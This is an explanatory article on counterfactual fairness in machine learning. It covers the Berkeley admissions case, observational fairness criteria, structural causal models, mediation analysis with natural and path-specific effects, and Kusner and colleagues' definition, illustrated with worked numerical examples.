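# Counterfactual fairness and the direct, indirect and spurious effects of protected attributes in machine learning

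## Causal models and the limits of comparing group averages

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for whether a machine-learning model treats people fairly with respect to a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which a decision must not wrongly depend. A model satisfies it if each person's prediction would have the same distribution had that person's protected attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed and named the criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Like other causal definitions of fairness, it relies on a model of how the protected attribute affects people's circumstances and the decisions they receive. Researchers turned to such models because inquiries into discrimination usually start from a gap between two groups' average outcomes, and the same gap can be consistent with several incompatible explanations.

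### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The standard illustration is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) examined 12,763 applications to the university's 101 graduate departments for the fall of 1973. The university admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44 percent) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (35 percent). If it had admitted men and women at the same rate, about 277 more women would have got in, and a shortfall that large would almost never occur by chance.

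Because each department's faculty made most of the admissions decisions, Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 departments they could test, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a total deficit of 26, and six had admitted significantly fewer men, a total deficit of 64. The researchers then calculated the expected number of women admitted to each department and added these numbers together. The total was 1,433, 60 fewer than the departments had admitted. In the four preceding years, the number of women admitted ranged from 4 below to 25 above the total expected by the same method, all within the range of chance.

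The figures for the six largest departments make the reversal easy to follow. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, an extract from Freedman, Pisani and Purves's statistics textbook (1998), breaks them down by department, and R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* gives the totals.

| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
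| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 44.5% | 30.4% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

(The 1975 article does not print these six rows. LSTbook's *UCB_applicants* (2025), the documentation for a teaching package, describes the origin of the data set as unclear.)

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and at a slightly lower rate in the other two, yet their overall rate was 14 percentage points lower. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened here because men and women tended to apply to different departments. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which accepted more than 60 percent of their applicants, but only 7 percent of the women did. Freedman and colleagues recomputed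 the overall rates as if men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions, and got 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women.

We can't tell from this arithmetic whether Berkeley discriminated. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees were fair on the whole, and attributed the gap in admission rates to an upbringing and schooling that steered women toward crowded and poorly funded fields. They noted that departments requiring more mathematics were easier to enter, but fewer women had the preparation. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants in English and 2 percent in mechanical engineering.

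But that conclusion depends on an assumption, which they stated openly, that the men and women applying in any one discipline were equally qualified. They thought it would be too difficult in practice to check this against grades and test scores. If the few women who applied to department B were better prepared than the men they competed with, similar admission rates there could themselves be a sign of discrimination. We also can't tell from the data why women applied where they did. Some departments may have had a reputation for treating women badly. The university may have given less money, and so fewer places, to fields that attracted women. Each of these explanations fits every number in the table, but who, if anyone, did wrong depends on which are true.

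### Fairness criteria that use no causal model

Some notation helps to keep the stories apart. Let A be the protected attribute, here sex, with A = 1 for women and A = 0 for men. Y is the outcome, meaning what happened or what someone wants to predict; at Berkeley it is the admission decision, with Y = 1 for admission. If the university trained a model on its old decisions, the model would be a predictor, and Ŷ stands for its output. X stands for all the observed features of a person other than A. The observed disparity is the difference in average outcome between the groups:

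E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]

For the whole campus, the gap was −0.097, almost ten percentage points to the disadvantage of women. Replacing Y with Ŷ in the same formula gives the disparity in a model's predictions.

Before 2017, most work on fair machine learning used criteria that do not require a causal model. Fairness through unawareness requires only that the model not use A as an input. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) for a yes-or-no prediction. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same actual outcome. In lending, the approval rate must be equal across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default.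 A weaker version, equality of opportunity, applies only to people with the good outcome, in this case those who would repay.

A rule can satisfy one of these criteria and fail the other. Suppose each of the six departments had filled its places by lottery, giving all its applicants the same odds without knowing anyone's sex. This rule satisfies fairness through unawareness. But it fails demographic parity, because it would have admitted about 45 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, nearly the same gap as the real one. Whether the lottery is unfair depends on how one judges the path from sex to department, and neither criterion contains any information about that path.

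In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a criterion observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of A, X, Y and Ŷ, that is, on how often each combination of values occurs. Demographic parity and equalized odds are both observational. Different causal mechanisms can produce the same joint distribution, and Kilbertus and colleagues proved that an observational criterion must then give the same result for all of them. More data of the same kind would not help, because the ambiguity remains even when one knows every frequency exactly.

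### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and of unobserved background factors, written U. A minimal model of the Berkeley admissions has three variables, A, Y and M, where M is the department a person applies to. M is a mediator, meaning that A affects it and it in turn affects the outcome.

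A = U_A

M = f_M(A, U_M)

Y = f_Y(A, M, U_Y)

U_M covers everything apart from sex that leads a person to one department or another, and U_Y covers everything else that decides an application, such as its quality and the mood of the committee. A causal graph leaves out the form of the equations and shows only an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows are A → M, M → Y and A → Y. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and often a stronger one than including it. Deleting A → Y assumes that no committee ever responded to an applicant's sex except through the department.

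A structural equation looks like a regression equation, but it is a hypothesis about how one variable comes to have its value, and its U term stands for real causes that the analyst has not measured. *Causal Inference in Statistics*, a textbook by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, explains that a regression equation describes the data, using the coefficients that fit best and an error term for whatever the fit leaves over.

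The difference matters when asking what would happen if a variable changed. An intervention, written do(M = m), sets a variable to a value from outside. In the model, this means replacing the equation for M with M = m and leaving the other equations unchanged. Selecting the people who happen to have M = m is a different operation. Among the applicants to department A, 88 percent were men, against 59 percent in the six departments together. Learning that someone applied to department A therefore raises the probability that the applicant is a man. A randomly chosen applicant assigned to department A would still have a 59 percent chance of being a man, because the assignment does not affect sex.

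The small model also omits variables, which can make its results misleading. Suppose an applicant's state of residence affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Men and women in the same department may then differ in residence, even if men and women as a whole do not, because both sex and residence affect which department an applicant chooses. A comparison within departments would mix the effect of sex with the effect of residence. Bickel and the statistician William Kruskal debated this possibility, and the admissions table cannot rule it out.

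### Computing a counterfactual

An intervention concerns a population, while a counterfactual concerns a particular individual about whom something is already known. A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for that individual had another variable been different. In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) defines it as the solution of the modified equations with the individual's background factors held fixed, and computes it in three steps called abduction, action and prediction.

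An invented example shows the steps. Applicants to a college take a test, and their scores follow the equation

X = 70 − 8A + U

where the 8 points reflect worse schooling for the group with A = 1, and U, which averages zero in both groups, covers everything else about the applicant. One applicant has A = 1 and a score of 67. To find the score this person would have had with A = 0:

1. Infer the background factors from what is known. Since 67 = 70 − 8 + U, U must be 5. This applicant did better than most people with the same schooling.
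2. Change the attribute. Replace the actual value A = 1 with A = 0, and leave U alone.
3. Recompute. X = 70 − 0 + 5 = 75.

If the college admits everyone with a score of at least 70, it rejects this applicant but would have accepted the same applicant with A = 0. The rule satisfies fairness through unawareness because it uses only the score. For the same reason, changing only the entry for A in the applicant's file would not reveal the problem. The difference appears only when one also recomputes the score, which is downstream of A. The result also depends on the first step, which uses the observed score of 67 to infer U. Without that step, do(A = 0) would give the population average of 70 instead of this applicant's 75.

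The evidence usually does not determine U exactly, so abduction yields a probability distribution over its possible values. Department A at Berkeley, for example, admitted 62 percent of men and 82 percent of women. Suppose the gap is wholly an effect of sex on the decision. Let U be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and let the department admit a man if U is at most 0.62 and a woman if U is at most 0.82. A man it rejected must have a U above 0.62. As a woman applying to the same department, he would have been admitted if his U was between 0.62 and 0.82, which has a probability of 0.20/0.38, or about 53 percent.

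If the department instead admits a woman when U is at least 0.18, the admission rates stay the same, and so do the results of any experiment that assigned sex at random. But every rejected man would now have been admitted had he been a woman. The counterfactual comes from the equations, and neither the admissions data nor the experiment would show which equation is right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling the specification of the functions "a strong assumption".

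### Direct, indirect and spurious influence

An analyst can use a causal graph to sort the sources of a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious influence. Direct influence runs from the protected attribute A to the outcome without passing through any mediator in the model, as when a committee marks down an application because a woman sent it. Indirect influence passes through a mediator, as when sex affects the choice of department and the department affects the chance of admission. Spurious influence arises when some other factor is associated with A and also affects the outcome, so it is not an effect of A. For example, a lender's customers from one ethnic group may be younger on average because of when their families immigrated. If younger borrowers default more often, the groups will differ in default rates without ethnicity having caused the difference. These labels depend on which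 variables the model includes. If the analyst adds a variable for the content of personal statements, some of the influence previously counted as direct may turn out to pass through it.

Writers on causal fairness disagree about which of these influences a predictor may carry. Kusner and colleagues take the strictest view of A's effects. They hold that the protected attribute should not affect an individual's prediction by any route, though their criterion does not restrict spurious associations. Others hold that only some causal pathways are unfair. Kilbertus and colleagues, for example, let an analyst declare a mediator acceptable, such as department choice at Berkeley. A third group divides the whole observed disparity into direct, indirect and spurious parts, so that a court or regulator can judge each separately. To measure direct and indirect influence, researchers drew on mediation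 analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how a cause produces its effect.

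## How mediation analysis defined direct and indirect effects

A cause can affect an outcome by several routes, and those routes can have opposite effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) borrows an example from a 1976 article by Germund Hesslow. A contraceptive pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes clots. The pill's total effect on a group of women therefore depends on how many would otherwise become pregnant. Its direct effect, the part that does not pass through pregnancy, reflects a biological relationship that should be much the same in every group.

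Hiring has a similar structure. A is again sex, M is now an applicant's qualifications, and Y is the decision to hire. An employer may treat women's applications differently, and women may also have had fewer chances to become qualified. Both contribute to the total effect of A on Y, but they require different remedies, so the size of each matters.

### Linear path analysis

The oldest method for separating the two is path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s and social scientists took up from the 1960s. In its usual form it assumes that every effect is linear. With one mediator, and leaving out constants, the model is:

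M = αA + U_M

Y = βA + γM + U_Y

The direct effect of A on Y is β. The indirect effect is the product αγ, because a one-unit change in A moves M by α, and each unit of M moves Y by γ. The total effect is β + αγ. Suppose a firm's female applicants have two fewer years of experience than its male applicants because of their sex (α = −2), the firm pays $2,000 for each year of experience (γ = $2,000), and it offers women $3,000 less than men with the same experience (β = −$3,000). The direct effect on pay is −$3,000, the indirect effect is −$4,000, and the total effect is −$7,000.

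In 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published what became the standard procedure for estimating these quantities. A researcher regresses Y on A to get the total effect, then adds M to the regression and takes the new coefficient on A as the direct effect. The drop from one coefficient to the other is the indirect effect. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (Lok, 2015) reports that their article had more than 52,000 Google Scholar citations by June 2015.

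The procedure fails when A and M interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Suppose the firm pays men $2,000 for each year of experience but women only $1,000. The penalty for being a woman then grows with experience, so there is no single direct effect. There is also no single product, because the two missing years cost $4,000 at the men's rate and $2,000 at the women's rate, and the method doesn't specify which rate to use. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, describes an extreme case in which the outcome requires both A and M, so A has no effect when M is held at zero but does when M is held at a high value.

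Interactions of this kind are a particular concern when the outcome is a yes-or-no event, such as getting a job or falling ill. Epidemiologists often adjust for a mediator and report the drop in an exposure's estimated effect as the share that the mediator explains. Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, tested this method on two artificial populations, each with a randomized exposure and no confounding. It worked only in the population where exposure and mediator did not interact in any individual. Measuring confounders better would therefore not be enough to make the method reliable.

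### What Robins and Greenland showed

Confounding is a problem even in a randomized trial. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can bias the estimate.

In an invented example, a school assigns half its students to a study program by coin toss. Half of all students are motivated and do their homework in any case, while the others do it only if they are in the program. Every student's exam score starts at 60. Homework adds 10 points and motivation adds 20. The program affects scores only by getting students to do their homework.

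| Students who do their homework | Who they are | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the program | All motivated | 90 |
| In the program | Half motivated, half not | 80 |

A researcher who compares students with the same homework habits would conclude that the program has a direct effect of −10 points, when its true direct effect is zero. The coin toss balances motivation between the program and control groups, but not between the students in each group who do their homework. Comparing equally qualified men and women in hiring carries the same risk, as did comparing men and women within departments at Berkeley.

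In the school example, measuring motivation would solve the problem. But Robins and Greenland also showed that randomizing the exposure alone does not separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. This holds even in a crossover trial, where each participant spends one period exposed and another unexposed. The researcher sees each participant's outcome under exposure with the mediator at its exposed level, and their outcome without exposure with the mediator at its unexposed level. To isolate the direct effect, the researcher needs to know what would happen if participants were exposed but their mediators stayed at the unexposed level. The trial shows this only for people whose mediators do not respond to the exposure.

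Robins and Greenland found that researchers can separate the two effects by randomizing both the exposure and an intervention that blocks the mediator's effect, provided that exposure and mediator never interact to cause the disease. Even then, ordinary adjustment is biased, so researchers have to use the G-computation algorithm instead. If exposure and mediator do interact, the trial cannot separate the effects. It can still show what fraction of the disease caused by the exposure could be prevented by controlling the mediator, which may be all that a health authority needs to know.

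According to Pearl's 2014 article, researchers took these results to mean that the separated effects had no empirical content and abandoned the subject for nine years.

### Controlled and natural effects

Pearl's 2001 paper revived it by distinguishing two kinds of direct effect. His main example is a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin may affect the disease itself, or it may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. Here A is the drug, M is the amount of aspirin and Y is recovery.

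Which effect matters depends on the decision. A health authority that wants to know whether the drug benefits patients, given the way they now use aspirin, needs the total effect. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs the controlled direct effects, which are the drug's effects when everyone takes a certain dose of aspirin and when no one takes any. If the manufacturer is developing a version of the drug that does not cause headaches, it may want to know whether the new version will still work. Patients on that version would take as much aspirin as they would without the drug. The manufacturer therefore needs the natural direct effect, which is the effect of the drug with each patient's aspirin held at that patient's own untreated level.

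Robins and Richardson (2010) point out in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that Pearl adopted his definition of the natural direct effect from Robins and Greenland, who had called it the "pure direct effect". Pearl's own contributions included formulas for computing natural effects from data and examples of decisions that depend on these effects.

To state the definitions precisely, let M(a) be the value an individual's mediator would take if A were a, and let Y(a, m) be the outcome with A set to a and M set to m. A nested counterfactual, Y(a, M(a*)), combines the two. It is the outcome with A set to a and the mediator at the level it would have had under a*, a possibly different value of A. In a structural causal model, one solves the equation for M using a*, then puts the result into the equation for Y together with a. The individual's background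 factors stay the same throughout:

Y(a, M(a*)) = f_Y(a, f_M(a*, U_M), U_Y)

If a and a* are the same, this is just the ordinary counterfactual Y(a). The effects of a change from A = 0 to A = 1 are then:

| Effect | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1) − Y(0)] |
| Controlled direct effect at M = m | E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] |

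The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when A stays at its original value but each person's mediator moves to the level it would have under A's other value. In the aspirin example, this means withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if given the drug. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding M constant blocks the path through M, but the direct path contains no variable that could be held constant to block it.

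In a linear model without interaction, both kinds of direct effect equal β and the natural indirect effect equals αγ, so the new definitions agree with path analysis. In other models, the controlled and natural effects can differ sharply. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works for this patient only with aspirin. The drug has a controlled direct effect on this patient when the aspirin dose is held above zero. Its natural direct effect is zero, because that effect is defined with aspirin at the dose the patient would take without the drug, which is none.

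### The ruling that Pearl took as a guide

Pearl based his definition of the direct effect in discrimination cases on *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a 1996 decision of the Seventh Circuit, a United States federal appeals court. FindLaw reproduces the opinion. Bethlehem Steel had fired Cathy Carson, a white employee, before her probationary period ended. She was a print shop clerk, according to District Judge Moody's order. She claimed that the company had fired her because of her race, in violation of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, although her supervisor and her replacement were also white.

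The district court considered the race of the plaintiff's replacement an obstacle to her claim. The appeals court disagreed, because discrimination law protects individuals rather than classes. It gave the example of an employer that keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of its staff, but keeps white workers who rank in the top half. A black worker at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white worker with the same rank would keep, and the employer cannot undo this by later hiring another black worker. The judges wrote that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and "everything else had remained the same".

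Carson still lost. The company said she was a mediocre employee who did not get along with her co-workers. She replied that a black co-worker was more to blame and should have been dismissed instead. The court held that its task was to decide whether race was the real reason for her dismissal, not whether the company had made a sound decision. It found no factual dispute that required a trial.

Pearl turned the court's question into the natural direct effect by reading "everything else" as the individual's other attributes, held at the values they would have had under the original value of A. On this reading, a suit concerns only whether the employer responds to sex itself, not how sex affects qualifications or how qualifications affect hiring. Pearl took the quotation from a secondary source, which has "had been the same" instead of "had remained the same". The original wording fits his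 definition slightly better, because attributes that remain the same keep the values they already have.

In his translation, Pearl starts with men and asks what would change if they became women. A woman who sues would start from her own situation and ask whether the employer would have hired a man with her actual qualifications, which means comparing Y(0, M(1)) with Y(1, M(1)). The choice of starting point can change the size of the effect.

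### A worked example

Suppose an employer's records show the following rates, where M = 1 for qualified applicants and M = 0 for the rest. The numbers are invented.

| | Share qualified | Hired if qualified | Hired if not qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (A = 0) | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Women (A = 1) | 40% | 30% | 10% |

The employer hires 38 percent of men (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) and 18 percent of women (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1). Sex and qualifications interact, because being qualified raises a man's chance of getting the job by 30 percentage points and a woman's by 20.

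If no unmeasured factor is a common cause of any two of A, M and Y, the total effect of moving from man to woman is the difference between the two hiring rates, 0.18 − 0.38 = −0.20. Under the same assumption, the controlled direct effect is −0.20 if everyone is qualified and −0.10 if no one is.

For the natural effects, one also needs the hiring rate for people whom the employer treats as women but who have men's qualifications, E[Y(1, M(0))]. The records contain no such group. Under the same assumption, however, one can combine women's hiring rates with men's qualifications:

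E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_m E[Y | A = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | A = 0)

This equation depends on an assumption about the same person under two different values of A (cross-world independence), which is contested because, as Lok notes, no experiment can ever test it. Subtracting E[Y | A = 0] gives Pearl's expression for the natural direct effect, and similar steps give the natural indirect effect. Researchers call these expressions the mediation formula:

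NDE = Σ_m (E[Y | A = 1, M = m] − E[Y | A = 0, M = m]) × P(M = m | A = 0)

NIE = Σ_m E[Y | A = 0, M = m] × (P(M = m | A = 1) − P(M = m | A = 0))

The natural direct effect is thus an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each level of the mediator is among men. The natural indirect effect keeps the men's hiring rates and changes only the mix of qualifications. If measured covariates C are common causes of the variables, one applies the formulas to people with the same C and then averages over the population.

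With the employer's numbers:

NDE = (0.3 − 0.5) × 0.6 + (0.1 − 0.2) × 0.4 = −0.16

NIE = 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = −0.06

It helps to see all four combinations of treatment and qualifications side by side.

| Share hired | With men's qualifications | With women's qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as men | 38% | 32% |
| Treated as women | 22% | 18% |

The records show only the 38 and 18 percent directly. The other two figures come from the mediation formula and depend on its assumptions.

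### Reading the effects as hiring policies

Pearl interprets each natural effect as the result of a policy. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers were instructed to treat men's applications as though they were women's. In the example, the share of men hired would fall from 38 to 22 percent. The natural indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if training gave men the same distribution of qualifications as women, which would lower the share from 38 to 32 percent.

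Starting from women gives more realistic policies than these two, which hardly anyone would propose. If the employer treated women's applications as it treats men's, the share of women hired would rise from 18 to 32 percent. If women had men's qualifications but the employer still treated them as women, the share would rise only to 22 percent. Pearl's 2014 article presents this as a choice between reducing employers' prejudice and reforming education, both of which cost money. For this employer, ending the unequal treatment would increase the share of women hired by more than three times as much as equalizing qualifications would.

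Pearl also suggests using the natural indirect effect to predict the gap that would remain if the law stopped employers from asking about sex and nothing else in an application revealed it. In the example, the predicted gap is 6 percentage points, which is correct if the employer applies its present hiring rates for men to everyone. If it applies its present rates for women instead, the gap is 4 points. The remaining gap depends on how the employer responds to the law, which the records do not show.

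These policies stop one variable from responding to another, whereas an intervention written with do() sets a variable to a chosen value. A headache-free version of the drug, for example, removes only the path from the drug to headaches, so patients still get headaches for other reasons. Pearl makes the same point about a firm that conceals a decision from a competitor. The firm has still made the decision, but concealing it shuts off the path that runs through the competitor's reaction.

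Robins and Richardson examine what such a policy assumes, using an example similar to Pearl's. Suppose manufacturers learn to remove nicotine from cigarettes, nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the cigarette has no effect on blood pressure. The heart attack rate among people who smoked the new cigarettes would then be E[Y(1, M(0))], where A is smoking and M is high blood pressure. An experiment with nicotine-free cigarettes could check this prediction, but an experiment that only sets smoking and blood pressure could not. The new experiment is possible because smoking is divided into two components, nicotine and the rest of the cigarette, that can be changed separately. A comparable division in hiring would separate the employer's perception of the applicant's sex from the influence of sex on the applicant's earlier life.

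### Why the two effects do not add up to the total

In the hiring example, the natural direct and indirect effects sum to −0.22, but the total effect is −0.20. They differ because sex and qualifications interact: replacing men's qualifications with women's lowers the share hired by 6 percentage points under the men's hiring rates but by only 4 under the women's. The natural indirect effect uses the men's rates, so adding it to the direct effect overstates the loss.

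To get from 38 to 18 percent correctly, one can first change how the employer treats the applicants, which lowers the rate from 38 to 22 percent. This is the natural direct effect. One then changes their qualifications while the employer treats them as women, which lowers the rate from 22 to 18 percent. The second change is the opposite of the natural indirect effect for a move from woman to man, which is +0.04. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus this reverse indirect effect:

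TE(0 → 1) = NDE(0 → 1) − NIE(1 → 0) = −0.16 − 0.04 = −0.20

Changing the qualifications first gives another version of the identity:

TE(0 → 1) = NIE(0 → 1) − NDE(1 → 0) = −0.06 − 0.14 = −0.20

In a linear model without interaction, reversing the change only reverses the sign of each effect, so the total effect is again the sum β + αγ. The patient who takes aspirin only when treated is the opposite extreme. If neither the drug nor aspirin helps alone, but the two together cure the patient, the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero and the cure comes entirely from the interaction.

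There may therefore be no single answer to how much of a disparity runs through qualifications. If women were hired at the same rates as men with the same qualifications, the difference in qualifications would still produce a gap of 6 points, or 30 percent of the total. But if women had men's qualifications and the employer treated them as it does now, the gap would shrink by only 4 points, or 20 percent. An employer defending its record could cite the larger share and a plaintiff the smaller, and both would be correct. Pearl distinguishes the same two shares in an invented study of a training program that raises the exam pass rate by 46 percentage points and also leads students to do more homework. The extra homework alone would produce less than 8 percent of that increase, but about 30 percent of the increase would disappear if the program did not lead students to do more homework.

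Some researchers define the indirect effect so that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Lok, for example, defines the natural indirect effect as E[Y(1) − Y(1, M(0))], which is −0.04 in the hiring example. In his 2014 article, Pearl objects that this convention measures the indirect effect in the opposite direction from the direct effect, which makes the two hard to compare. This disagreement over which quantity to call the indirect effect doesn't change the four hiring rates in the table, but it can lead two papers to report different indirect effects from the same data.

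### Path-specific effects

With more than one mediator, there may be many paths from A to Y, and an analyst may want the effect along only some of them. Pearl's 2001 paper defines this path-specific effect by letting the change in A pass only along the chosen paths. Every arrow outside those paths carries to the variable it points to the value that its cause would have had without the change.

Suppose sex affects an applicant's field of study, M₁, and score on an employer's test, M₂. The field also affects the test score, and the employer takes both into account but does not know the applicant's sex:

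M₁ = f₁(A, U₁)

M₂ = f₂(A, M₁, U₂)

Y = f_Y(M₁, M₂, U_Y)

An analyst wants to isolate the path A → M₁ → M₂ → Y, along which sex affects the field, the field affects the score, and the score affects the decision. For a change from man to woman, the test score must respond to the field the applicant would have chosen as a woman, M₁(1). It must not respond to sex in any other way, so A stays at 0 in the equation for M₂. The employer must also continue to see the field the applicant would have chosen as a man, M₁(0), because the arrow from field to decision is not on the chosen path. The outcome is therefore:

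f_Y(M₁(0), f₂(0, M₁(1), U₂), U_Y)

Subtracting Y(0) gives the path-specific effect for that applicant. The natural direct and indirect effects are special cases of path-specific effects. In a model with one mediator, switching off A → M leaves the direct effect, and switching off A → Y leaves the indirect effect.

The definition can express fine distinctions. Someone might accept the influence of an applicant's field of study on the test score, if the test measures skills that the job requires, but object if the employer also prefers certain fields for their own sake. However, to separate these influences, the calculation must give the applicant's field two values at once, one for the test and another for the employer. Pearl noted that one cannot compute this effect from data even if there are no unmeasured common causes.

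## The position that a protected attribute should have no effect at all: counterfactual fairness

Anyone who uses path-specific effects to test fairness has to decide which paths are unfair. Kusner and colleagues' main definition avoids that decision by ruling out every path from the protected attribute to the prediction.

### The definition

A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a,

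P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a*) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a* that A could take.

The part after the vertical bar is the same on both sides. It describes the actual person and is evidence about their background factors, U. Ŷ(a) is the prediction with A at its actual value. Ŷ(a*) is the prediction for the same person with A set to a*, after recomputing every feature that depends on A. Each side is a probability because the evidence may leave U uncertain.

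In the earlier example, a college's applicants have test scores that follow X = 70 − 8A + U. Admitting everyone who scores at least 70 is not counterfactually fair, as the case of the applicant with A = 1 and a score of 67 showed. If the college first adds 8 points to the scores of applicants with A = 1, the rule is counterfactually fair, because the adjusted score is 70 + U whatever the value of A.

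The adjusted rule can treat two people with the same score differently. An applicant with A = 0 who also scored 67 has U = −3, and the college rejects this applicant while admitting the one with A = 1. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. Their criterion compares each person only with a counterfactual version of that person, not with other people who have the same score but a different A, since those people generally have different background factors.

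Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what A does not affect, but some summaries of the criterion omit this restriction. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the criterion as requiring the same loan decision for an applicant of a different race or gender, "provided all other attributes remain constant". Taken literally, this would leave the test score at 67, and the college's original rule would pass.

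The definition doesn't require a predictor to be accurate. A model that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies it, and so does a lottery with the same odds in the actual and counterfactual worlds, even though the two draws might differ. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version in which the two predictions must match with certainty, but they preferred the original, partly because they were unsure whether independent random noise is unfair.

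Kusner and colleagues also considered a related measure from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's textbook. It is the probability that a person's decision would have been different under another value of A, with the actual decision included as additional evidence. They think this is useful for auditing an existing process. It is less useful for designing a new predictor, because the predictor's decisions do not exist yet and so can't be used as evidence.

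### The case for ruling out every path

One argument for the criterion is that it protects individuals. A weaker test would require only that the distribution of predictions be the same whether everyone's A were set to 0 or to 1. A predictor could pass that test while discriminating on the basis of sex against half the population and in favor of the other half. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about demographic parity. A university could equalize its admission rates for men and women by admitting women who had faced few barriers and leaving out those who had faced more.

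Protection at this level requires claims about what would have happened to particular people, which are harder to support than claims about averages. Kusner and colleagues reply that the weaker test does not avoid such claims, because anyone who uses it and adds that large individual gains and losses are not canceling out is implicitly making one.

Their other main argument is that the recorded outcome Y, which equalized odds and equality of opportunity use as their standard, may itself reflect discrimination. In one of the paper's examples, a city wants to predict crime but has only arrest records. Segregated housing has put people of different races in different neighborhoods, and the police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily. Residents' arrest records therefore differ by race even if people of every race break the law equally often. A model could predict arrests with the same error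 rates for every race and still reproduce the pattern of policing.

The argument also applies when the record is accurate. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire qualified members of one group, and some of those people then default on their loans. A model that predicted every default correctly would satisfy equalized odds, but it would not be counterfactually fair, because some of these borrowers would have had jobs and repaid their loans if they had belonged to another group. A counterfactually fair lender would instead consider their qualifications and other factors that A does not affect.

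This shifts part of the cost of the employers' prejudice to the lender, which did not cause that prejudice. Kusner and colleagues concede that banks may see this as unfair. They suggest that fair lending could weaken the discrimination over time, for example by helping more businesses owned by women succeed, but they do not estimate the size of this effect.

Predictive parity requires that, among people who receive the same prediction, the outcome Y occurs equally often in every group. When the groups' outcome rates differ, an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equality of opportunity. Kusner and colleagues respond that this conflict can be set aside if the protected attribute A has affected Y, because both criteria compare predictions with Y, which is then the wrong standard.

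The definition treats every effect of A in the same way, so someone can accept all of this about arrests and prejudiced employers and still reject it. At Berkeley, it would count an applicant's choice of department as tainted if sex influenced it. Kusner and colleagues sketch a path-dependent variant for cases like this. They also defend the assumption that race and sex can be causes, which every version of the definition needs.

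### How to build a counterfactually fair predictor

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to predict only from variables that A does not affect. In a causal graph, the descendants of A are the variables reachable from A by following the arrows. Changing A cannot change a non-descendant, so any function of non-descendants gives the same prediction in both worlds. The background factors in U are also non-descendants, because nothing in the model causes them.

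A predictor may use a descendant of A if the dependence on A cancels out, as when the college adds 8 points to some scores. This is the exception, and Kusner and colleagues build their method on non-descendants.

The rule would allow a lender to use the race of an applicant's mother, because it affects the applicant's race but is not an effect of it. Kusner and colleagues attribute this apparent loophole to the list of protected attributes, which should normally include the causes of any attribute already on it.

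They distinguish three levels of assumption, from weakest to strongest. At Level 1, the predictor uses only observed non-descendants of A, so the modeler needs to know which features A affects but does not need any equations. But race and sex may affect nearly everything in a person's file, leaving few features to use. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) shows how much this restriction can reduce accuracy, using causal graphs from earlier research. On a standard dataset of German borrowers, a model with all the features correctly ranked a random pair of one good and one bad credit risk 76 percent of the time. A model restricted to non-descendants did so 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

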